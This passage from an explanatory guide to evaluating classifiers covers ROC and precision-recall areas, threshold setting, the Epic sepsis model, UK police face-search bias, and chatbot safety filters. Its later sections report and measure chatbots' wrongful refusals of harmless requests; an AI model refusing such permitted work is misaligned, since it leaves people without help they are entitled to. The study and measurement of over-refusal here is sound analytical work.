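*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, still warns that the ROC area can be deceptive when real cases are rare, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the same view. Van Calster and colleagues do not consider the ROC area misleading and recommend it to medical researchers, along with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. They object to the precision-recall area because it has no clear interpretation and ignores correct rejections, which usually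 matter in medicine.

Some recent papers report both ROC area and a precision-recall measure. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses average precision to choose between models because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases. It warns against comparing average precision across datasets. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, rescales the precision-recall area so that random guessing scores zero at any prevalence. This separated two models with similar ROC areas (86.9% and 85.4%). But the rescaled area has no lower limit, and one model scored −71.6 on its worst species against a median of 0.87, so a few species dominated the average.

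### When curves cross

The choice of area matters most when two curves cross. Suppose a second message filter scores 60% of harmful messages above every harmless one, because those 60% repeat known threats word for word. It ranks the other 40% randomly against harmless messages, so its ROC area is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.80.

| | Original filter | Rival filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.92 | 0.80 |
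| Precision-recall area at 1% prevalence | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% | 37% | 60% |
| Recall at a false-alarm rate of 10% | 76% | 64% |
| Lowest total cost if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms | about 11,970 | 8,000 |
| Lowest total cost if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | about 31,600 | 40,000 |

The ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 4.5%. A company that can tolerate a rate of only 1% should buy the rival, despite its smaller ROC area. But if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the original filter is better, even though the rival has the larger precision-recall area. Harmful messages are equally rare in both cases, so their rarity doesn't determine which area to use.

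Davis and Goadrich give a starker example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One curve has a ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514. The other has a larger ROC area, 0.875, but a precision-recall area of only 0.038.

### Measuring the part of the curve in use

A company that knows roughly what false-alarm rate it will operate at can measure that part of the curve directly. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the highest recall that a classifier reaches without exceeding that rate. The message filter's recall is 37% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 14% at 0.1%. Researchers test reasoning models as safety filters at such low rates.

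The reverse measure fixes recall and reports the false-alarm rate. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) uses a recall of 95%. At that recall, the message filter would flag 36% of harmless messages. For models that can abstain, a risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among their answers against coverage, the share of inputs they answer.

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low, so *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) limits the share of flags that are false rather than the false-alarm rate. If at most half of the flags may be false, the message filter's recall is about 18%. This result depends on the prevalence of positives in the test set.

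A partial area is the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false-alarm rates. Richardson and colleagues recommend measuring it up to a rate such as 10% and rescaling it so that random guessing still scores 0.5. They compared an advanced model with a simple one at predicting which parts of an antibody bind to its target. The full ROC areas were 0.89 and 0.87, but the partial areas differed by 0.07.

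The limit on the false-alarm rate should be close to the rate the company will use. Averaged over false-alarm rates up to 10%, the rival filter's recall is 62% and the original's is 59%, so they look almost equal. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rival's recall is 23 percentage points higher.

Van Calster and colleagues object to all partial areas, because a minimum recall of 90% or a cap on false alarms can imply very different threshold probabilities at different prevalences. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Their version covers only a plausible range of threshold probabilities, and therefore of cost ratios, as a decision curve does. It also penalises poor calibration. They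 reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most evaluations used a single fixed threshold or only the top-ranked items.

### How many examples a rare error needs

A classifier can produce no false alarms in a test and still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent negatives is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. To show that a filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, or about 4,750 with one.

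A good filter can easily fail such a test. If its actual false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it will average 1.5 false alarms in 3,000 messages and has a 22% chance of raising none. The developer should plan for a larger sample.

The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends on the number of positives in the sample. A random sample of 5,000 messages contains about 50 harmful ones when prevalence is 1%. If a filter catches 40 of them, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is even less certain, because in a test set with 3,000 negatives, the three or four highest-scoring negatives determine the threshold.

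Analysts often estimate the uncertainty in the area under a curve with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the area each time. Van Calster and colleagues did this 1,000 times with data on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, and got a ROC area of 0.91 with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.93. The bootstrap doesn't help when a test has produced no false alarms, because every new sample will also have none.

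Labelling errors can badly distort the measured rate of a rare error. Suppose a test set has 10,000 messages labelled harmless, but 20 are threats that the labellers overlooked. A filter with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags about ten of the truly harmless messages. If it also catches half of the overlooked threats, it appears to raise 20 false alarms, twice the true number. Rechecking those 20 flags would take little time and correct the false-alarm rate, but the measured recall would still be too high, because it would leave out the ten threats that both the labellers and the filter missed.

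## Setting a threshold on real data and keeping it valid

The calculations so far treated the message filter's two bell curves as known, but engineers with a real filter must estimate them from a sample of labelled messages. They usually split the data, calibrate the scores, choose a threshold on data the filter wasn't trained on, confirm the result on a fresh test set, and monitor the filter in use.

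### Splitting the data

A filter scores better on its training examples than on new ones, because training fitted its weights to those examples. Engineers therefore divide the labelled messages into at least three parts: one for training, one for calibration and choosing the threshold, and one for a final test. Near-copies have to stay in the same part. If one sender posted the same threat 50 times and the copies end up in both the training and test sets, the measured recall will partly reflect memorization. Splitting by date makes the test harder, because a filter trained on messages up to June and tested on messages from July has to handle new topics and slang, as it will in use.

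Cross-validation lets every example in a small dataset be used for both training and evaluation. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) used it to build a detector of statements that a source text doesn't support. Goswami and Kurra trained on four fifths of the data, scored the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every example had a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. They used these scores to calibrate the detector, to choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with at least 70% precision, and to report performance. The reported precision on dialogue was 70.6%, but this is weak evidence that precision will stay above 70% on new examples, because the threshold was chosen to meet that minimum on the same examples.

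### Calibrating the scores

A reliability diagram compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Engineers sort held-out messages into bands by predicted probability and plot the share of each band that was harmful against the band's average prediction. A calibrated filter's points lie on the diagonal. If 55% of the messages in the 70% band are harmful, that point falls below the diagonal and the filter is overconfident there. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of messages in each band.

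Both tools work poorly when real cases are rare. In a sample of 5,000 messages, 1% of them harmful, the message filter would assign a probability above one half to only about seven, so the right side of the diagram would be mostly noise. The expected calibration error would probably be small anyway, because nearly all the predictions are close to zero.

Platt scaling converts a score *s* into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

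p = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Software finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the held-out labels most likely. For the message filter at 1% prevalence, the correct values are *a* = 2 and *b* = −6.6.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, a constant *T* that divides the logit. The logit is the number a neural network usually computes before turning it into a probability, and with two classes it is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 3 means a probability of 95%, and dividing it by 2 gives 1.5, or 82%. This can correct a model that is consistently too confident, but not one trained on the wrong mix of examples. For example, the filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages gives 50% instead of 1% for a score of 1. Its logit there is zero, which stays zero whatever *T* is. Platt scaling can fix this by changing *b*.

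A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow almost any shape but needs more data. Goswami and Kurra used it for two of their three tasks and Platt scaling for the third.

None of these methods moves a lower-scoring message above a higher-scoring one, so engineers who set the threshold by a limit on false alarms rather than by costs can skip this step.

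### Choosing a threshold and testing it

Suppose the engineers want a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and have set aside 1,000 harmless messages. They choose the lowest threshold that meets this limit on the sample, so ten of the messages score above it. If they then test the threshold on the same 1,000 messages, they will measure a rate of 1% whatever the true rate is. The true rate will be above 1% about 58% of the time.

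An exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound allows for this uncertainty. The 95% upper bound is the true false-alarm rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few false alarms. For ten false alarms in 1,000 messages, it is about 1.7%. To bring the bound below 1%, the engineers have to raise the threshold until only four of the 1,000 messages score above it. Tong and colleagues' stricter rule uses the same binomial calculation.

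Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee but reduces recall less. The number of false alarms plus one, divided by the number of harmless messages plus one, must be no more than 1%, which in this case allows nine false alarms. If the engineers repeated the procedure many times with new samples, the false-alarm rate would average no more than 1%, but it could be higher for the one threshold they use. The method also works for other kinds of loss if the loss has an upper limit and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious.

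| Rule for a 1% ceiling | False alarms allowed in 1,000 | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Typical recall of the message filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample rate of at most 1% | 10 | 58% | 39% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 46% | 37% |
| Clopper-Pearson bound, 95% | 4 | 3% | 28% |

More data makes the strict guarantee cheaper. With 10,000 harmless messages, the Clopper-Pearson rule allows 83 false alarms, and typical recall is about 35%.

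Precision is harder to guarantee because it can fall as well as rise when the threshold goes up. Engineers who try many thresholds are more likely to find one that passes by luck, so they need a stricter test for each, or a fixed order for testing them. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a tutorial for the MAPIE software library, demonstrates the problem with simulated scores for a language model that checks answers for hallucinations. The code sets thresholds on 5% of the data and tests them on the other 95%. The thresholds that looked best on the small sample gave the hallucination flags a precision of 82.8% on that sample and 80.6% on the test data, barely above the 80% target. Thresholds chosen with a 90% guarantee had precisions of 89.6% and 87.3%, but left 8% of answers undecided.

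The final test set gives an unbiased result only once. If the filter fails and the engineers adjust the threshold until it passes, they have tuned the threshold on the test set and need new test data.

### When the data drift

All these guarantees assume that future messages resemble the sample. Drift is a change in the data that makes this assumption false. In the simplest kind, prevalence changes but harmful and harmless messages each keep their old distribution of scores. Engineers can then correct calibrated probabilities without retraining:

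new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds are prevalence divided by one minus prevalence. If harmful messages rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, the prior odds rise from 1/99 to 3/97, so they grow by a factor of 3.06. A message whose estimated probability of being harmful was 30% had odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 3.06 gives odds of 1.31, or a probability of 57%. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the probability threshold stays at 4.8%, but the score threshold falls from 1.80 to 1.24.

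The correction fails when the scores themselves shift. Suppose the filter has a threshold of 2 and the share of messages it flags rises from 2.75% to 3.7%. Harmful messages may have tripled from 1% to 3% of traffic, or they may still be at 1% while new slang has raised every harmless message's score by 0.15. In the second case, applying the correction would lower the threshold and add even more false alarms. The shift in scores also changes the ratio of the two curves' heights by a different amount at each score, so no single multiplier can correct the probabilities. The engineers need new labels to recalibrate or retrain the filter.

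Labelling a few hundred flagged messages would distinguish the two cases, because about 40% of the flags would be correct in the first and 13% in the second. Checking recall also requires labelling a random sample of the unflagged messages.

A system's scores can differ from its test scores as soon as it goes live. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* describes two tests of a camera system that looks for people on a police watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found a recall of 89%. University of Cambridge researchers ran a field experiment with paid actors and found a recall of 50.7% at the threshold that Essex Police used. The force had earlier promised a threshold of 0.6 to keep false alarms even across groups, but that figure came from tests of another company's algorithm.

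### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model updated its scores every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

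Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, so its recall was 33%. NEJM Journal Watch put its precision at 12%. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what doctors were already doing.

Epic replied that the threshold was low and that hospitals need to tune the model before deploying it, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the alerts but could only have lowered recall further. The model's ROC area was only 0.63, so the threshold was not the only problem. The model also did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict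 depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the sites, they found the threshold that gave 60% recall at each one. The shares of visits flagged, in the last row below, are calculated from their other figures.

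| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% recall (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| ROC area | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits flagged | about 19% | about 15% | about 8% | about 5% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The second version is clearly better than the first, which had a precision of only 7% to 14% on the same patients at the same recall. Comparing Michigan's new figures with those from 2021 is less reliable, because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

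The recall of 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against using scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, recall there falls to about 42%.

The precision figures count each visit once, but staff deal with individual alerts. At the same thresholds, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays. When it counted every prediction separately instead of using each patient's highest score before sepsis, the ROC area fell from 0.86 to 0.62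 and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%.

Once a model is in use, its alerts can also change the labels used to judge it. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. This could make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small. The study did not measure whether the model reduced deaths.

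### Police face searches in Britain

British police forces use the Police National Database to search about 19 million custody photographs for a face from CCTV or a phone. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they make around 25,000 such searches a month. An algorithm from the company Cognitec scores how similar two faces are, and a threshold on that score can limit the list of possible matches.

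The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The researchers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't. Here recall is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person, and the false-alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in it that returned anyone.

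| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reported that police chiefs had known since September 2024 that the facial recognition system made more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council's documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

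Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that an official inspection has since confirmed the change and its reversal, though the article dates both to November 2024. The inspectors found that the higher setting reduced successful matches as well as false ones. The 56% and 14% figures include every search that returned a candidate, right or wrong, so the drop between them doesn't measure how many real leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered recall only from 99% to 92%. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly of good quality, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that a threshold may need adjusting for the images police use.

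The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office says the operational setting returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, recall above 99% corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner at the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told the regulator about the bias despite regular contact.

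### One threshold, unequal errors

A single threshold produces equal error rates only if the scores have the same distribution in every group. In the laboratory's test they didn't:

| | False-alarm rate at 0.80 | Recall at 0.80 | False-alarm rate at 0.85 | Recall at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 98.0% |
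| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| White women | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| White men | 0.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

At 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as one for a white woman who wasn't in it. The database held about 30,000 images from each of the six groups, so a larger number of Black women in it can't explain the gap. The algorithm gave higher scores to images of two different Black women than to images of two different white women. This can happen when an algorithm was trained on too few faces from one group to tell them apart well.

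These errors put people in the database at risk, since a false match can make them suspects. The number of candidates from each group also depends on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory calculated that at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of false top matches if each group were searched for equally often. If the searches followed the mix of people arrested, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%.

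Separate thresholds could reduce the differences with little loss of recall. With a threshold of 0.85 for Asian people and Black women and 0.80 for everyone else, every group in the table has a false-alarm rate of at most 1.2% and a recall of at least 98%. A single threshold of 0.85 gives the same maximum false-alarm rate, but recall falls to 95.3% for Black men and about 97% for white people.

To use separate thresholds, though, an officer or another algorithm would have to guess an unknown person's ethnicity and sex from what may be a blurred image, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. Explicitly treating people differently by race might also be unlawful. In the figures above, the same test results were used to choose the thresholds and to evaluate them. The test included only 60 Black women, and their false-alarm rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points,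 so the thresholds would need testing on new data.

Equal error rates wouldn't make matches equally reliable either, because the share of searches for people who are in the database may differ between groups. An alternative is to calibrate the scores within each group and apply one probability threshold to everyone. A match at the threshold would then be equally likely to be correct in each group, but the error rates would generally differ, and the police would still need to know which group each person belonged to.

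A better algorithm would reduce the need for this choice. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia and says it can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. The inspectors want the new national system in place by December 2027. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects that police are still using the old algorithm.

The main safeguard for now is that trained officers are meant to check every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors found that investigators didn't always do this, and they couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that 22 forces had sent no audit return or an incomplete one.

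## Safety filters: missed harm against wrongful refusal

A company that runs a chatbot can stop harmful requests by screening requests and replies with a separate filter, or by having the chatbot's own model refuse. Both methods sometimes stop harmless requests too. Such a wrongful refusal, also called over-refusal, is a false alarm, while a miss occurs when the chatbot helps with a harmful request. Refusing for safety is different from abstaining for lack of knowledge.

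### An explicit threshold and an implicit one

Many filters are language models that read a text and answer "Safe" or "Unsafe". Before answering, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so engineers can use the probability of "Unsafe" as the score and set a threshold on it.

A chatbot's own refusals have no such setting. Training on requests to answer and requests to refuse makes the model more likely to refuse some requests than others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures this tendency by adding up the probabilities that a reply starts with each phrase on a fixed list of refusals, such as "I cannot". Developers can shift the tendency with more training or standing instructions, but they can't set it to an exact false-alarm rate.

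Some services combine two kinds of filter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a two-stage filter for cyberattacks. A small classifier called a probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

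### What a 1% false-alarm rate means at scale

If a service receives 100 million harmless requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a million wrongful blocks a day, and a rate of 0.1% means 100,000. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked on average once every five days at 1% and once every 50 days at 0.1%. Nurses and security engineers would be blocked more often, because they ask far more questions that look dangerous than most people do.

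If the service also receives 100,000 harmful requests a day and its filter separates the two groups as well as the message filter does, the results are:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 37,000 | 63,000 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 14,000 | 86,000 | 12% |

Even at the stricter setting, about seven blocks in eight are wrong.

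A second stage that rechecks the requests flagged by the first can reduce wrongful refusals. If the first stage wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and the slower second model has to read only about 2% of the traffic. But the second stage can also clear harmful requests that the first had flagged. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful requests that reach it, the pair catches 81%.

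### Reasoning helps accuracy and hurts recall at strict limits

Some newer filters write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps when false alarms have to be rare. They had models judge whether a request or reply was safe, using nine test sets, and whether source documents supported an answer, using six.

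The study tested eleven models. Three were fine-tuned, or trained further, for their task: a version of Llama-3-8B for safety, and Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B for hallucinations. The other eight worked zero-shot, from instructions alone. Five of these were ordinary language models from the Llama and Qwen families, and three (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a DeepSeek-R1 model) reason by default. Each model did its task once with reasoning and once without. The accuracy figures below use a threshold of 0.5, and the recall figures are for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

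| Model and task | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall with reasoning | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned, safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned, hallucinations | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, fine-tuned, hallucinations | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-shot, safety | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
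| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-shot, hallucinations | 83.8% | 81.7% | 32.6% | 51.0% |
| QwQ-32B, zero-shot, safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| QwQ-32B, zero-shot, hallucinations | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Across the 19 combinations of model and task, reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 and lowered average recall in all 19, though sometimes by only a point or two. Results on single test sets varied more. On questions about Covid-19, for example, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. The gap also narrows when more false alarms are allowed. With a false alarm rate of up to 5%, Lynx-8B had slightly higher recall with reasoning (60.5% against 59.0%), but the fine-tuned safety filter still had much higher recall without it (62.6% against 46.0%).

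Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the models at several points in their reasoning and read off the probability of "Unsafe" each time. For a harmless request to write a script for a short video about making money with AI tools, the probability started at 9% and reached 99% after the model wrote that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams. The average probability across many false alarms rose in the same way.

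Harmless requests with very high scores matter most when the limit on wrongful refusals is strict. If 2% of harmless requests score 0.99, a 1% limit forces the threshold above 0.99, and the filter misses every harmful request that scores 0.99 or lower. Without reasoning, more of the filter's wrong verdicts had middling scores, so a higher threshold could remove them and still catch many harmful requests.

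For the fine-tuned safety filter, reasoning also lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to 0.86. The accuracy gain from reasoning may therefore come partly from where the 0.5 threshold happened to fall, and engineers might have achieved the same gain without reasoning by moving the threshold.

As their main remedy, Chegini and colleagues propose running the model with and without reasoning and averaging the two scores. On hallucinations, this raised QwQ-32B's recall to 58.0%, better than either method alone, with an accuracy of 86.0%. The evidence is weaker for safety, where averaging barely changed Llama-3-8B's recall and left Qwen2.5-32B's at 33.0%, below the 36.1% it reached without reasoning. Averaging also requires running the model twice.

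Changing the prompt helped less. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one test set, but models without reasoning still did better overall. Asking models to state their confidence as a number worked badly, with zero recall on several test sets.

Two later papers support this. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a small classifier and a reasoning filter on the same data. Reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and the small classifier kept far more recall at a strict false-alarm rate. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning filter's scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-alarm limit. Na suggests that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, so it might still be useful on harder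 cases. A buyer who needs a low false-alarm rate should ask for recall at that rate, because a more accurate filter can have lower recall there.

### Measuring wrongful refusal

Testers measure wrongful refusal with harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, two early collections. Another language model sorts each reply into direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and the wrongful-refusal rate is the share of replies in either refusal group.

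Measured refusal rates depend on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the main information. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale, from a direct answer to a reply that lectures the user or ends the conversation. A reply that leaves out key details scores 2. A test that looks only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss such a reply.

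It depends even more on the prompts:

| Test | Models | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's harmless requests on sensitive topics | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 0.05%, 0.13%, 0.23% |
| XSTest | six models, August 2026 | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Opus 5 | 17.4% blocked by the filter, a further 6.2% refused by the model |
| FalseReject | six models, August 2026 | 15.2% to 45.2% |

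The first row comes from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review of that model's system card, and the others come from Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). None of these rates can be used directly in the calculation for 100 million requests, because test builders choose prompts likely to cause refusals, while most real requests are about things like recipes and spreadsheets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a filter with a false-alarm rate of 4.00% on such a test, and the same caution applies to that rate.

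On OR-Bench-Hard, the separate filter caused about three quarters of the wrongful refusals for Opus 5. The refusal rates in Anthropic's system card for that model come from tests without the production filters, so they correctly describe the model's own behaviour but exclude the refusals that users get from the filters.

Testers need to report the rates of missed harm and wrongful refusal for the same model, with the same filters and instructions in place. Either rate alone means little, since a model can avoid all wrongful refusals by answering everything, or all missed harm by refusing everything.

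Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests. The review of the system card for its successor, Opus 4.5, gives a figure of 99.78%. If the two tests are comparable, unsafe responses fell from 1.24% to 0.22%, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests on potentially sensitive topics rose from 0.13% to 0.23%. With ten such harmless requests for every harmful one, Opus 4.5 would wrongly refuse about one more harmless request than Opus 4.1 for each additional harmful request it stopped. The review describes the higher refusal rate as acceptable because the test covers only potentially sensitive topics.

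Scores this close to perfect barely distinguish one model from the next, and Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 adds harder versions of both tests. Anthropic found in June 2026 that, on tests of cyber-related coding, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Judged on only one of those results, Sonnet 5 would seem clearly better or worse than Sonnet 4.6.

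The filters for Opus 5 come closer to improving on both counts. Anthropic reports that they block far less defensive security work than those for an earlier model, Fable 5, and catch nearly the same share of harmful requests. But some of the gain comes from changing what counts as harmful, because Anthropic decided to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which the older filter blocked.

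### Replies between yes and no

A request about a virus might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. A general explanation could help the student without helping the attacker much, but a model that can only answer in full or refuse must either risk helping the attacker or turn away the student.

OpenAI tried to avoid this choice in GPT-5 with a method called safe completions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the user's apparent intent, so its model o3 could answer one request in full and refuse another that asked for the same information. With the new method, OpenAI evaluates the reply instead and trains the model to respond in one of three ways: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

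During training, each reply earns a reward equal to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns 0. A bare refusal and a general answer both score 1 for safety, but the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and the general answer 0.6, so those are their rewards. Training therefore favours the general answer. A refusal can also earn a high reward if it offers useful alternatives and a clear explanation, because both count towards helpfulness.

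Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to give safe completions, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained to give safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe as the other model otherwise. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though those models differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

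Human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model wrote them. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful 30% of the time.

The human ratings are the best evidence, since OpenAI's own models did most of the other grading. The helpfulness averages include only replies that the grader considered safe, so the two models' averages can cover different prompts. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. A bare refusal gets the lowest score and safety advice the next lowest, so much of the gain could come from more informative refusals. The controlled model also did slightly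 worse than the other model on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less severe.

Safe completions don't remove the threshold either. Someone still has to decide how much detail makes a reply dangerous, and a student who needed that detail still doesn't get it. *Refuse without Refusal* counts a general answer as a refusal if it withholds what a harmless user asked for. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's existing line between answering and refusing but makes the refusals more constructive.

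### How cautious should the default be?

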